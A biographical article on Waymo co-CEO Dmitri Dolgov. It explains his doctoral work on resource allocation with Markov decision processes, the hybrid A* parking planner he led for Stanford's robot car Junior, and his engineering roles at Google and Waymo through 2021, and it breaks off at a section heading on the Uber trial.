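# Dmitri Dolgov: from doctoral research to co-CEO of Waymo

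## Training in Moscow and Michigan, to 2006

Dmitri Dolgov is a computer scientist and co-CEO of Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. He has shared the post with Tekedra Mawakana since 2021, according to The Stanford Daily's *Waymo co-CEO Tekedra Mawakana outlines vision for a world of autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo runs robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) puts the company's total at more than 200 million fully autonomous miles. Ann Arbor SPARK's *A2 Mobility Tech Meetup* lists the cars' sensors as cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. On the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for such cars, a Level 4 car needs no human driver within a defined area and set of conditions, while a Level 5 car would need none anywhere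 a person could drive. In *Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov discusses “prescience and patience”* (2025), an interview with his old university's magazine, Michigan Engineer, Dolgov placed Waymo at Level 4 and declined to predict a date for Level 5.

In his curriculum vitae, Dolgov (2008) lists a bachelor's degree (June 1998) and a master's (June 2000) in applied physics and mathematics from the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, both in its Department of Quantum Electronics. He spent the summer of 1996 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, working on computer simulations of an experiment to observe neutrons turning into antineutrons. In 1997 he worked on anti-virus code for McAfee in Moscow, then worked part-time as a software engineer for another Moscow employer until he left for the United States in 2000. At the University of Michigan he earned another master's degree (May 2002)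 and a doctorate (February 2006), both in computer science with a focus on artificial intelligence. Edmund Durfee supervised the doctorate. From May 2004 Dolgov also worked part-time for Toyota in Ann Arbor.

Dolgov's CV dates his doctorate to February 2006, as does the page for the dissertation itself, Dolgov (2006), *Integrated Resource Allocation and Planning in Stochastic Multiagent Environments*. Michigan Engineer gives 2008, which is almost certainly a mistake. The CV also lists second place in the 2007 AAMAS/Victor Lesser Distinguished Dissertation Award, which honours theses on systems of several interacting decision-makers. This supports the 2006 date, because IFAAMAS's *Victor Lesser Distinguished Dissertation Award* states that the foundation makes each award in the year after the defence. For 2006 the foundation names only the winner, Vincent Conitzer, so Dolgov's second place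 rests on his own CV. However, the official list has no runners-up for any year before 2011, so the omission is little evidence against it.

### The problem of the thesis

The dissertation concerns the division of scarce resources among "agents", which can be people, companies or robots. Suppose a delivery firm wants to bid for a forklift. The forklift is worth whatever the firm can earn with it over the coming years, using trucks that may break down, so the firm has to plan before it can name a price. But it cannot plan until it knows which equipment it will have. *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (Dolgov and Durfee, 2006), the journal paper that presents much of the thesis work, describes this as a cycle of dependency between two problems that researchers usually treat separately.

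The items can't be valued separately, because a forklift earns nothing without a truck. Planning for every possible bundle of equipment and comparing the results is practical with three kinds of resource, which make only 2³ = 8 bundles. But each bundle needs its own plan, and a hundred kinds of resource make 2¹⁰⁰ bundles, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

To describe the planning half, Dolgov and Durfee used a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty. It has four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability p(s′ | s, a) that this action leads to state s′. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Later rewards count for less than present ones, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. The optimal value function V(s) is the total discounted reward that an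 agent can expect if it starts in state s and always acts as well as possible:

V(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) }

The value of a state, V, is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted average value of the states that action may lead to. V appears on both sides of the equation, so one has to solve the equations for all the states together.

In the paper's delivery example, a firm starts with a truck in good condition. Delivering appliances earns 10 a year but wears the truck, while delivering furniture earns 5 and does negligible damage. In the second year, the firm can service the worn truck, which earns 9 and restores its condition, or deliver appliances again for 10 with a 10% chance of a breakdown. Repairing a broken truck earns 1 for that year and returns it to good condition. These figures come from the paper's diagram, and the discount factor is 0.9.

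Take the policy of delivering appliances with a good truck, servicing a worn one and repairing a broken one. It gives three equations:

V(good) = 10 + 0.9 V(worn)

V(worn) = 9 + 0.9 V(good)

V(broken) = 1 + 0.9 V(good)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives V(good) = 18.1 + 0.81 V(good), so V(good) = 18.1 / 0.19 ≈ 95.3. Then V(worn) ≈ 9 + 85.7 = 94.7 and V(broken) ≈ 1 + 85.7 = 86.7. All three match the values Dolgov and Durfee published.

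We still need to check that no other choice does better. The only close alternative is to deliver appliances for one more year with the worn truck instead of servicing it. The firm can then expect 10 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 94.74 + 0.1 × 86.74) ≈ 94.54, about 0.2 less than the 94.74 it can expect from servicing. Delivering only furniture is far worse, earning 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 in all.

In the next version of the example, every job needs a truck, appliance deliveries also need a forklift, and repairs also need a mechanic. These cost 2, 3 and 4, and the firm has a budget of 8, so it cannot afford all three. A firm that starts with a good truck should buy the truck and the forklift. It still gets the full 95.3, because regular servicing keeps the truck from breaking and the firm never needs a mechanic. A firm that starts with a broken truck needs the mechanic, so it has to give up the forklift and can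 deliver only furniture, for a total of 1 + 0.9 × 50 = 46. The best policy, and therefore the value of a forklift, depends on the state in which the firm starts, whereas in an ordinary MDP one policy is best from every starting state.

### Solving both halves at once

Dolgov and Durfee combined the choice of resources and the choice of plans in a single mixed integer program, rather than trying to value the bundles faster. Such a program is an optimisation problem with linear formulas in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. *Optimal Resource Allocation and Policy Formulation in Loosely-Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Dolgov and Durfee, 2004) had already used this method for teams that share a goal. The journal paper also covers agents who compete.

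The program has two kinds of unknown. The first, xᵐ(s, a), is the expected number of times that agent m takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. A full set of these numbers fixes a policy: in each state, take the action whose number is above zero. The second, δᵐ(o), is a switch, equal to 1 if agent m receives resource o and 0 if it does not. The solver looks for the values that maximise Σ rᵐ(s, a) xᵐ(s, a), the total expected reward of all the agents together, under four conditions:

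- For each agent and each state s′, Σₐ xᵐ(s′, a) = αᵐ(s′) + γ Σ pᵐ(s′ | s, a) xᵐ(s, a), where αᵐ(s′) is the chance that the agent starts there. An agent can act in a state only as often as it arrives in it.
- The resources that an agent receives must fit its own limits. For the firm above, 2δ(truck) + 3δ(forklift) + 4δ(mechanic) ≤ 8.
- The agents together cannot receive more of a resource than exists: Σₘ δᵐ(o) ≤ the supply of o.
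- For each agent and resource, (1/X) Σ xᵐ(s, a) ≤ δᵐ(o), where the sum runs over the actions that need o and X is a constant large enough to keep the left side at or below 1.

The fourth condition connects the two halves. If a plan uses the forklift at all, the left side rises above zero and the switch must be 1. This suits equipment, which a firm must have on hand whether it uses it once or every day. The switches also make the problem NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every instance. A computer could solve the program efficiently without them.

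The combined program's advantage is that it needs fewer yes-or-no variables. It uses one for each agent and kind of resource, while an auctioneer who lists every bundle needs one for each agent and bundle. With two delivery firms and three kinds of resource, that means 6 variables instead of 16. With a hundred kinds, it means 100 variables per agent instead of up to 2¹⁰⁰.

Competing firms might exaggerate their needs, so Dolgov and Durfee used the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, a known type of auction in which a winner pays the amount by which its presence reduces what the others get. Their contribution was to let each agent submit its whole MDP as its bid, along with its resource needs and limits, instead of a price for every bundle. The auctioneer then solves the combined program once with all the agents, and again without each agent in turn to calculate the payments.

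The truck example shows how the mechanism sets a price. Two firms, both starting with good trucks, compete for one forklift; trucks are plentiful. The second firm earns 12, rather than 10, from its first year of appliance deliveries, so it should get the forklift. If it had not taken part, the first firm would have received the forklift and a value of 95.3. Instead, the first firm delivers furniture for 50. The second firm therefore pays the difference, 95.3 − 50 = 45.3. This payment does not depend on what the second firm reports about its own earnings, so it gains nothing by lying. The mechanism also gives the highest total value across the firms, and no firm is worse off for taking part.

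Such a bid reveals a lot about a business. Dolgov and Durfee proposed that each agent disguise its program with a change of variables before submitting it. The auctioneer can still find the right allocation, but infinitely many MDPs would fit what it receives. The agent's budget and resource needs, however, remain visible.

### How well it worked

The tests simulated delivery agents on a grid, with random delivery sites and limited room to carry equipment, and used a commercial solver on a Pentium 4 computer. With five agents, the combined program became much faster than the standard auction as the number of resource types grew. The comparison favored the standard auction because it left out the time agents would need to value their bundles, which was most of the work in these tests. With 25 agents and ten resource types, the combined program took about 30 minutes on average.

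In the headline result, the method solved a problem with up to 2¹⁰⁰ possible bundles, "in minutes" according to the abstract and in under one minute according to the section on experiments. This is a real achievement, but the two methods were not timed against each other at that size. Dolgov and Durfee reported that their attempts to run the simpler auction on larger problems were futile, so 2¹⁰⁰ is the number of bundles that auction could have had to consider. The speed also depended partly on the set-up. In the largest tests each action needed just two resources, however many types existed, which limited conflict between the agents. When the needs of each action grew in step with the number of types, running times rose much faster. Dolgov and Durfee argued that the first case is more natural. For example, a furniture delivery firm that starts delivering pizza may need new equipment for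 pizza, but its furniture deliveries need nothing new. That is plausible for a delivery firm, but they gave no data from real firms to support the argument.

Two assumptions limit the method more seriously. The first is that the auctioneer hands out all the resources before anybody acts and cannot move them later. The second is that the agents affect one another only through the resources, so once each has its share, nothing that one does can change another's rewards or chances. This condition holds for two firms that want the same forklift, but not for two trucks that meet at a junction. Dolgov and Durfee called both assumptions critical to their results, and noted that if competing agents could affect one another after the allocation, their bidding would be much more complicated to analyze.

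The journal paper deals mainly with equipment that survives use, and its MDPs list every state individually, which becomes impossible for large problems. The dissertation also covers resources that agents use up, such as fuel, and MDPs with compact descriptions that can represent an enormous number of states. A year later, Dolgov and two Toyota colleagues, James and Samples, wrote that allocating resources only once was limiting where agents come and go. Their paper, *Combinatorial Resource Scheduling for Multiagent MDPs* (2007), extends the program to decide which agent holds each resource at each moment.

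### The equation that Dolgov traces to Waymo

In a 2024 talk at Michigan, Dolgov picked out one equation that appears both in his thesis and in recent Waymo papers, the state-action value function, and Michigan Engineer asked him about it the following year. He explained it as a way to ask how good the long-run outcome will be if one takes a given action now and then keeps to one's strategy. For a policy π, the usual formula is:

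Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) Vπ(s′)

Here Vπ(s′) is the value of continuing from s′ under π. In the earlier truck example, with a worn truck and the best policy from then on, Q is 94.74 for servicing and 94.54 for another year of appliances, so the firm chooses servicing. The optimal value V(s) is the highest Q available in state s.

The continuity Dolgov describes is real, but he did not discover the equation. Dolgov and Durfee presented the value equations as background and cited Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook for the details, and the 2007 paper credits its version to Richard Bellman, the mathematician who developed this approach in the 1950s. Almost any thesis on MDPs would contain these equations. The new part of Dolgov's thesis was the program that allocates resources and plans their use at the same time. It assumes that probabilities are known and that agents do not affect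 one another once they have their resources, and neither assumption holds for a car in traffic. The continuity from Michigan to Waymo lies in the general framework of scoring each action by its long-run consequences and picking the best. Dolgov's own account allows for this reading, since he described the thesis as largely theoretical work on simplified problems and said that Waymo had since built large machine-learning models on the same foundations.

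## Toyota, Stanford and the robot car Junior, 2004 to 2009

Dolgov started working on cars before he finished his doctorate. His CV lists a part-time research internship at Toyota's laboratory in Ann Arbor from May 2004 to February 2006, on safety systems for several vehicles at once. He became a postdoctoral researcher there in March 2006, with Sebastian Thrun, a roboticist at Stanford University, as his academic adviser. In August 2006 he became both a senior research scientist at Toyota and a visiting research scientist at Stanford. He helped program Stanford's robot car, a Volkswagen named Junior, and held both posts when it raced in 2007.

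Dolgov's CV gives his employer as the "Toyota Research Institute" for every year from 2004, but his 2005 paper on collisions gives it as the Toyota Technical Center, at the same address. Toyota set up the Toyota Research Institute of North America on the Technical Center's campus on 1 April 2008 (Toyota, 2008), and Dolgov probably used the new name for his earlier years too. The better-known Toyota Research Institute is a separate artificial intelligence and robotics company with headquarters in Silicon Valley. Toyota announced it in November 2015 (Toyota, 2015), and in 2016 the company announced plans for its own office in Ann Arbor (Toyota Research Institute, 2016). Dolgov had left Toyota in 2009.

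Dolgov first applied his theoretical work to cars during the internship. In *Efficient Linear Approximations to Stochastic Vehicular Collision-Avoidance Problems* (2005), he and Laberteaux treated a two-way street as a Markov decision process, the model of step-by-step decisions from his thesis. The street is a grid on which the software controls one car and tries to avoid the others, which move with the traffic at varying speeds and change lanes at random. The number of possible situations multiplies with every added car. By the paper's measure, the size of the exact problem rises from 4 × 10⁹ with three cars to 6 × 10²⁸ with nine.

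Dolgov and Laberteaux solved the problem exactly for two cars at a time, then estimated the value of a full street as a weighted sum of these small solutions. The computer then had to find only the weights, which reduced the problem size for nine cars to 12,060. On a scale where random driving scores 0% and a drive without any collisions scores 100%, the resulting strategies averaged at least 92%. This figure is conservative because even a perfect driver may be unable to avoid every collision on a crowded street. The model is far simpler than real traffic, since it assumes that the software knows where every car is and that the other cars move mostly independently. Dolgov and Laberteaux intended the system to warn and advise a human driver.

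### Junior in the Urban Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, had already held two desert races for driverless vehicles, and Stanford won the second in October 2005. In DARPA's third competition, the Urban Challenge, cars with nobody inside had to drive through a mock town among other traffic, obey California's driving rules and park. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008) reports that 89 teams registered. Only 11 qualified for the final, in Victorville, California, on 3 November 2007.

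Stanford's entry was a 2006 Passat estate. *Junior*, by Montemerlo, Becker and colleagues, lists five kinds of laser sensor, five radars and a satellite-aided navigation system. The main sensor for obstacles was a lidar on the roof. Its 64 lasers spun at up to 15 turns a second and scanned all around the car except for a blind spot behind it, which other lasers covered. DARPA supplied a digital map of lanes, stop signs and parking lots, but the car had to find obstacles and other vehicles itself.

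Junior drove 55.96 miles in just over four hours of running time, at an average of 13.7 miles per hour. It finished second, behind Carnegie Mellon University's car, Boss, and ahead of Virginia Tech's. It hit nothing and, according to DARPA, broke no traffic rule. But it once turned left uncomfortably close in front of another robot travelling at 20 miles per hour. The team had reduced the car's safety margins for merging because it had been too cautious in qualifying, and later concluded that they had reduced them too much. The race was easier in important ways than driving in a real city. Junior could not handle traffic lights, and the team had done no experiments with cyclists or pedestrians.

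The Junior paper has 25 authors, some of whom later worked with Dolgov at Google, and does not attribute parts of the software to individuals. The best evidence of his share comes from his Stanford home page, where he wrote that he "contributed to path-planning algorithms" for the car, and from the 2008 paper on the planner that Junior used for parking lots, U-turns and blocked roads. He is first author of that paper, ahead of Thrun, Michael Montemerlo and James Diebel. He seems to have been the lead on that planner, though not its only builder.

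Dolgov's planner was one of several in Junior. A route planner calculated the expected cost of reaching the next checkpoint from every point on the map, using much the same value equation as Dolgov's thesis, except that it minimised costs instead of maximising rewards. No source credits Dolgov with that module. On ordinary roads, a second planner simulated a set of paths roughly parallel to the centre of the lane and chose the one with the lowest cost. Montemerlo and colleagues acknowledged that this lane planner could not handle a blocked road or a parking lot, where there is no lane to follow. In these places Junior switched to Dolgov's planner. Boss also had one planner for lanes and another for parking lots.

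### How hybrid A* finds a path

The starting point is A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard search method from the 1960s. It divides the map into cells and explores outwards from the start. At each step it picks the position with the lowest sum of the cost of getting there and an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal. It then "expands" that position by working out which positions can be reached from it. If the estimate is never too high, the first complete path A* finds has the lowest cost of any path on the grid.

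Ordinary A* moves from the centre of one cell to the centre of another, which gives a path with sharp corners that a car cannot follow, because it cannot turn on the spot or slide sideways. In *Practical Search Techniques in Path Planning for Autonomous Driving*, Dolgov, Thrun and colleagues solved this by storing an exact position and heading in each cell. They called the method hybrid-state A*, usually shortened to hybrid A*. Their grid covered 160 by 160 metres in half-metre cells, with the heading divided into 5-degree steps, for a total of about 7.4 million cells.

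Suppose a car with a turning radius of 6 metres stands at x = 10.20, y = 5.10 and faces along the x-axis. The planner simulates one metre of driving with the wheel fully to the left. The car turns by 1/6 of a radian, about 9.5 degrees, and ends at x = 11.20, y = 5.18. Ordinary A* would move it to the centre of the grid cell, say x = 11.25, y = 5.25 with a heading of 7.5 degrees, which the car cannot reach with this manoeuvre. Hybrid A* keeps the exact position and heading and starts the next simulated step from them, so the steps form a path that a car can drive. The planner simulates reversing in the same way, but adds a penalty for driving backwards and for each change of direction.

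Hybrid A* keeps only one exact position per grid cell. If two routes reach the same cell at slightly different angles, the planner drops one of them, possibly the one that led to the best path. It is therefore not guaranteed to find the best path. It can even miss a path that exists, and Montemerlo and colleagues noted that this happens more often with coarser grids.

### Making the search fast

With millions of cells, the speed of the search depends on its estimate of how much driving remains. The simplest estimate is the straight-line distance to the goal, which is a poor guide when a car is next to its parking space but facing the wrong way. Dolgov and colleagues used two better estimates.

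One estimate ignores obstacles but accounts for the car's turning limits. It measures how far the car would have to drive to reach the goal at the right angle if the ground were empty. Because this distance does not depend on sensor data, the team could calculate a table of distances in advance and rotate it to fit each new goal. In one test scene, the estimate cut the number of positions the planner had to expand from 21,515 to 1,465.

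But an estimate that ignores obstacles can lead the search into dead ends, and in a harder scene the planner expanded 68,730 positions. Adding the other estimate cut this to 10,588. That estimate ignores the car's turning limits and measures the shortest way around the obstacles on a flat map, as if the car could move in any direction. It takes little computation and reveals the dead ends. Neither estimate is ever too high, so the planner can safely use the larger of the two at each position. The counts come from single scenes, but Dolgov and colleagues also reported that in real driving the first estimate alone reduced the search nearly tenfold compared with straight-line distance.

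The search tries only a few steering angles, so it comes near the goal but almost never lands exactly on it. To finish the path, the planner also occasionally calculates the shortest drivable curve directly to the goal, ignoring obstacles, and then checks it against the map. If the curve hits nothing, the planner can use it to complete the path exactly. Mathematicians had already worked out these curves, named after Reeds and Shepp, for a car that can reverse. Far from the goal, most such curves would hit something, so the planner tries them rarely at first and more often as it gets closer.

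### The Voronoi field

The shortest path around a parked car scrapes its bumper, so a planner must also account for distance from obstacles. The usual method is a "potential field", a penalty that grows as the car nears an obstacle. A simple version is α / (α + d_O), where d_O is the distance to the nearest obstacle and the constant α controls how quickly the penalty fades. This works in the open but fails in a narrow gap, where every point is close to an obstacle. The penalty is high throughout the gap, so the planner may treat it as closed.

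Dolgov and colleagues replaced this with what they called the Voronoi field. It uses the generalised Voronoi diagram, which consists of the lines that run midway between neighbouring obstacles. If d_V is the distance to the nearest of these lines and d_max is the range beyond which obstacles no longer matter, the penalty is:

ρ = [α / (α + d_O)] × [d_V / (d_O + d_V)] × [(d_O − d_max)² / d_max²]

for d_O up to d_max, and zero beyond it. The first factor is the ordinary field. The last one makes the penalty fade smoothly to nothing at the edge of its range. The middle factor is the important one: it is 1 at the surface of an obstacle and 0 on the midline, however narrow the gap.

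One passage between two long walls might be 3 metres wide and another 8 metres wide, with α = 1 metre and d_max = 5 metres. These values are only for illustration.

| Position | d_O (m) | d_V (m) | Ordinary field | Voronoi field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m passage, midline | 1.5 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 3 m passage, 0.75 m from a wall | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| 8 m passage, midline | 4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
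| 8 m passage, 0.75 m from a wall | 0.75 | 3.25 | 0.57 | 0.34 |

The second row, for example, is (1 / 1.75) × (0.75 / 1.5) × (4.25² / 5²) ≈ 0.21. The ordinary field penalises the middle of the narrow passage twice as much as the middle of the wide one, although the car can get no farther from the walls there. The Voronoi field penalises neither. It also penalises a car less for driving 0.75 metres from a wall in the narrow passage than in the wide one, where the car has room to move away.

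Dolgov and colleagues cited earlier uses of both potential fields and Voronoi diagrams in robotics. They added a way to scale the penalty to the room available. They did not try to steer the car along the midlines, which a car with a limited turning circle cannot follow. The search finds a path by other means, and the field only adds a preference.

### Smoothing the path

The path from the search is drivable but often contains odd swerves, because the planner could choose from only a few steering angles. A second phase treats the path as a string of points p₁, p₂, … and shifts them little by little to reduce a total cost:

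w₁ Σ ρ(pᵢ) + w₂ Σ σ(|pᵢ − oᵢ| − d) + w₃ Σ σ(Δφᵢ / |Δpᵢ| − κ) + w₄ Σ |Δpᵢ₊₁ − Δpᵢ|²

The first sum is the Voronoi field. The second penalises points closer than d to the nearest obstacle, oᵢ. In the third, Δpᵢ is the step from one point to the next and Δφᵢ is the change of direction there, so their ratio measures how sharply the path bends. This sum penalises ratios above κ, the sharpest bend the car can make. For the car with a 6-metre turning radius, κ is again 9.5 degrees per metre. The last sum is zero when all the steps have the same length and direction, so it favours an even path. The function σ is a squared penalty, and the weights w₁ to w₄ set the relative importance of the four sums.

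The points are still half a metre to a metre apart, and a car that followed the straight lines between them would jerk its steering wheel. So the planner inserts extra points and moves only these to make the curve as gentle as possible. Dolgov and colleagues avoided the more obvious method, drawing a smooth curve called a cubic spline through the points, because cubic splines can swing wildly when the points are close together.

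Smoothing improves a path only locally. It can straighten a swerve, but it will not reroute the car to the other side of a pillar, even if that route is better. Dolgov and colleagues wrote that the search usually ends near the best path, so smoothing frequently reaches it, but they gave no figures for how often.

### How well it worked

A full cycle of search and smoothing typically took 50 to 300 milliseconds. Planning had to be fast because the car discovered obstacles as it went and had to replan while moving. In the race, Junior used the planner for U-turns on blocked roads and for parking.

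Dolgov and colleagues called its performance in such tasks "flawless", but softened this to "near-flawless" in the abstract of the later version in the *International Journal of Robotics Research*. The race did not test the planner very hard. Montemerlo and colleagues reported that the parking lots had few obstacles, and that DARPA's officials paused the robots when traffic jams formed, so Junior had no chance to use hybrid A* to get out of them. On a dirt road, Junior tried to plan a way around a robot that had stopped in front of it, but there was not enough room, and it shuffled back and forth until the other robot moved. The most difficult example in the 2008 paper, a maze, was a simulation.

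The planner is also designed to manoeuvre among stationary objects. It does not predict what other drivers will do, and separate software decided when Junior could enter a junction or merge. If the planner found no way through a parking lot, Junior temporarily erased its map, in case an object that had since moved away was still marked as an obstacle. As a last resort, after a long period without progress, the car would use hybrid A* to reach a nearby waypoint and ignore all traffic rules. That might be acceptable on a closed course with officials watching, but clearly not on a public road.

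### Parking after the race

In 2008 and 2009 Dolgov worked on two weaknesses of the planner. The first was the weights in the smoothing formula. Somebody has to choose them, and a small change can make a car drive too close to obstacles or swing too wide. Dolgov, Thrun and two machine-learning researchers, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, addressed this problem in *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation* (Abbeel et al., 2008). They observed that showing good driving is often much easier than describing it in numbers, so their algorithm infers the weights from a few demonstrated drives. They tested it on a robotic car in a parking lot. The car still plans its own path and learns from people only how to weigh one aim against another.

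The second weakness was that hybrid A* takes no account of how people use a parking lot. Its cost function does not favour driving along the rows over cutting diagonally across empty spaces. On his home page, Dolgov described parking lots and construction zones as chaotic but with a good deal of structure, which a robot should learn to recognise. A 2008 paper he wrote with Thrun was about detecting the main directions of such a place from sensor data. *Autonomous Driving in Semi-Structured Environments* (Dolgov and Thrun, 2009) covered mapping and planning there. Dolgov also wrote a 2009 paper with four others on driving in a multi-level car park.

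According to his CV and home page, the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* named Dolgov one of "AI's Ten to Watch" in 2008. He also wrote on his home page, "As of February 2009, I work for an advertising company," presumably a joke about Google.

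## From Google engineer to Waymo's chief technology officer, 2009 to 2021

In January 2009 Google started a self-driving car project, internally called Project Chauffeur. Dolgov joined in February, according to his home page. In a late 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had seen the Urban Challenge and believed in the technology. According to Michigan Engineer, about a dozen engineers fitted a Toyota Prius with off-the-shelf sensors and a PC to find out how hard it would be to make the car drive itself.

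The team set itself two goals. One was to drive 100,000 miles in autonomous mode, far more than anyone had done; Junior had covered about 56 miles in its race. The other was to complete ten difficult routes of 100 miles each without human intervention. One route covered the freeways and bridges of the San Francisco Bay Area. Others followed mountain roads around Lake Tahoe or went through downtown Palo Alto and San Francisco. The team reached both goals in 2010, after about a year and a half.

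That was fast, but the car had to finish each route only once. Suppose it needed help once every 100 miles on average, at random moments. It would still complete a 100-mile route without help on about 37% of attempts, so with a few tries at each route it could finish all ten. A taxi with nobody at the wheel could not rely on retries. In the podcast, Dolgov similarly distinguished between doing something once with a prototype and engineering a product with measured performance. For him, the main lesson of those years was that the problem looked solvable, although the team had seen only a glimpse of its complexity.

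### "One of the founders"

Waymo's current biography, *Dmitri Dolgov*, describes him as "one of the founders of the Google self-driving car project". Scale AI used nearly the same words to introduce a talk he gave as co-CEO, and Michigan Engineer called him a co-founder in 2025. The Computer History Museum's *Dmitri Dolgov*, a biography from his time as chief technology officer, uses the more modest phrase "one of the original members".

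Histories of the project usually name two founders: Thrun, Dolgov's former adviser, and Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked with Thrun on Google's Street View. In 2008 Levandowski converted a Prius to drive itself across the San Francisco Bay Bridge for a television programme, and the car's success helped persuade Google to approve a project of its own. BuzzFeed News also reported, in *Former Uber CEO Travis Kalanick Grilled In Self-Driving Car Suit*, that Levandowski helped start Google's effort in 2009.

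"Original member" is a more exact term for Dolgov than "founder", though "founder" is defensible if it covers everybody on the first team. No source credits him with helping to get the project approved, and according to his own home page, he started the month after it began. "Original member" also fits his own account. In Waymo's *EmTech Digital Recap* (2019), an edited interview from a technology conference, he said that "a small group of us came together", and he told the podcast that he had written "one little part of the planner" for Junior.

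### Titles and responsibilities

Dolgov was leading the project's software by August 2014, when Reuters' *Look, no hands! Test driving a Google car* (2014) gave his title as lead software engineer. Some accounts say he became head of software only in 2016, replacing Chris Urmson, who left that year. This is probably wrong, or at least misleading. One of the press articles behind the claim appeared in September 2015, before Urmson left. Urmson had led the whole project, so his exit more likely widened Dolgov's responsibilities than put him in charge of software for the first time.

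Google hired John Krafcik, a former head of Hyundai's American business, as the project's chief executive in September 2015, and he stayed in charge when it became Waymo in December 2016. Krafcik made agreements with carmakers, including Fiat Chrysler and Jaguar Land Rover, to supply the vehicles, while Dolgov ran the engineering.

Dolgov was still vice president of engineering in February 2018, when he testified in court under that title. He became chief technology officer (CTO) within the next year, as the press was calling him that by February 2019 and Waymo did so in its conference recap that March. He seems to have kept the earlier post too, since the Computer History Museum lists both titles and says he is in charge of all of Waymo's self-driving hardware and software.

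Dolgov was named as an inventor on more than 90 patents by September 2018. Such patents often list several inventors, so the total is a poor measure of his individual work. Later that year he and Krafcik shared *Smithsonian* magazine's American Ingenuity Award for technology.

### Giving up driver assistance

After reaching its first two goals, the team decided to build a product. Its first idea was a driver assistance system for freeways, which was much less ambitious than a robotaxi, and it worked on this for the next couple of years. Dolgov put the system at about Level 3 on the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale, which means that the car drives itself in limited conditions but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. Around 2013 the team dropped the idea in favour of cars that need no driver.

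Dolgov told the podcast that building a driverless car is "fundamentally different" from building a driver assistance system. Designers of a driver assistance system can leave the hardest situations to the driver. A driverless car has nobody to hand over to, so it must either cope with a situation or recognise that it cannot and stop somewhere safe. It also needs backups for parts whose failure a human driver could cover. A company could therefore spend years improving a driver assistance system without getting much closer to a driverless car.

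Dolgov later called the change "exactly the right decision" and acknowledged that full autonomy had not been the aim in the early days. He described it as the team's decision, and no source shows who proposed it or whether he supported it at the time. By 2014 Google had built small two-seat electric test cars with a top speed of 25 miles per hour and no steering wheel or pedals.

### Safety and the speed limit

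In August 2014 Dolgov took a Reuters journalist on a 25-minute ride through Mountain View in a Lexus converted to drive itself. A test driver sat behind the wheel in case something went wrong, and Dolgov sat beside him and entered the destination on a laptop. In the only incident, the Lexus braked when an oncoming car seemed about to turn across its path. Dolgov said he was motivated by the number of people who die in car accidents every year. "This could change that," he said.

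He also said that the car mostly kept to the speed limit, but that the software could go up to 10 miles per hour over it when traffic warranted. Research showed that driving at the limit could be dangerous when other cars were going much faster. In Britain, where the government was about to run its own trials, a transport department spokesman responded that speed limits would still apply to driverless cars (Road Safety GB, *Google's driverless cars designed to exceed speed limit*, 2014).

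Dolgov had a point, since a slow car in fast traffic forces others to brake or overtake. But speed also makes a crash worse. A moving car's energy grows with the square of its speed, so an extra 10 miles per hour adds about a third at 65 miles per hour and nearly doubles it at 25. The case for exceeding the limit is much stronger on a freeway than on a residential street. Dolgov referred to the research only in general terms and did not draw this distinction.

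Six years later he described the cars' behaviour differently. When the podcast's host suggested that drivers sometimes have to bend the rules, Dolgov replied that Waymo's cars would follow the rules and do the safest thing in all situations. His model was a good limousine driver, who is smooth and predictable but still assertive. He added that rolling through stop signs and making wild lane changes don't usually get anyone there faster. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless Waymo had changed its policy on speeding in the meantime, although the host did not ask about speed limits in particular.

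### Machine learning, maps and simulation

The cars in the DARPA races already used some machine learning, for example to classify terrain. At the 2019 conference Dolgov dated the big change to 2012 and 2013, when deep learning took off. Researchers on the project worked with Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group, to adapt convolutional networks to recognise pedestrians. These networks learn visual patterns from examples, so programmers do not have to write rules for what a pedestrian looks like.

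Dolgov said that the error rate fell by a factor of about 100. He gave no starting rate and did not describe the test, so the figure shows a large improvement on one task but not how reliable the new software was. He credited the work to researchers on the project and at Google Brain.

The engineers then extended deep learning to simulation, to predicting what other people will do, and to making driving decisions. By 2019, Dolgov said, almost every part of the system used it. He also said it helped to have a working system already, because the old software supplied training data for the new software and a baseline to compare it with.

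Like Junior, Waymo's cars start with a map of the roads. Dolgov described the maps as "priors", meaning information a car has before its sensors detect anything. When one car comes across an accident or a new construction zone, it uploads the information and the rest of the fleet receives it. The cars cannot depend on the map or these updates, because a map may be out of date and a connection may fail. According to Dolgov, each car could drive with no connectivity.

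The project began with a commercial lidar that cost about $75,000. In 2017 Waymo cut the cost by roughly 90% by building its own. Dolgov told the podcast that the fifth-generation hardware, introduced in 2020, had five lidars, six radars and 29 cameras, and that the lidars were almost entirely Waymo's own work. He saw an advantage in designing the sensors and the on-board computer together, because the machine-learning models could then use the raw sensor data.

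To check new software, Waymo searched its driving data for unusual situations, used them to train and test individual models, and ran the entire system in simulation. Testing the models individually is not enough because a more accurate pedestrian detector, for example, could make the car drive worse if the planning software had adjusted to the old detector's mistakes. This takes a great deal of computing, and Dolgov called being part of Alphabet a tremendous advantage.

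Dolgov was responsible for much of this work as head of software and then of engineering. The 2008 paper on hybrid A* makes it fairly clear what he built himself, but there is no comparable source for these years.

### The Uber trial

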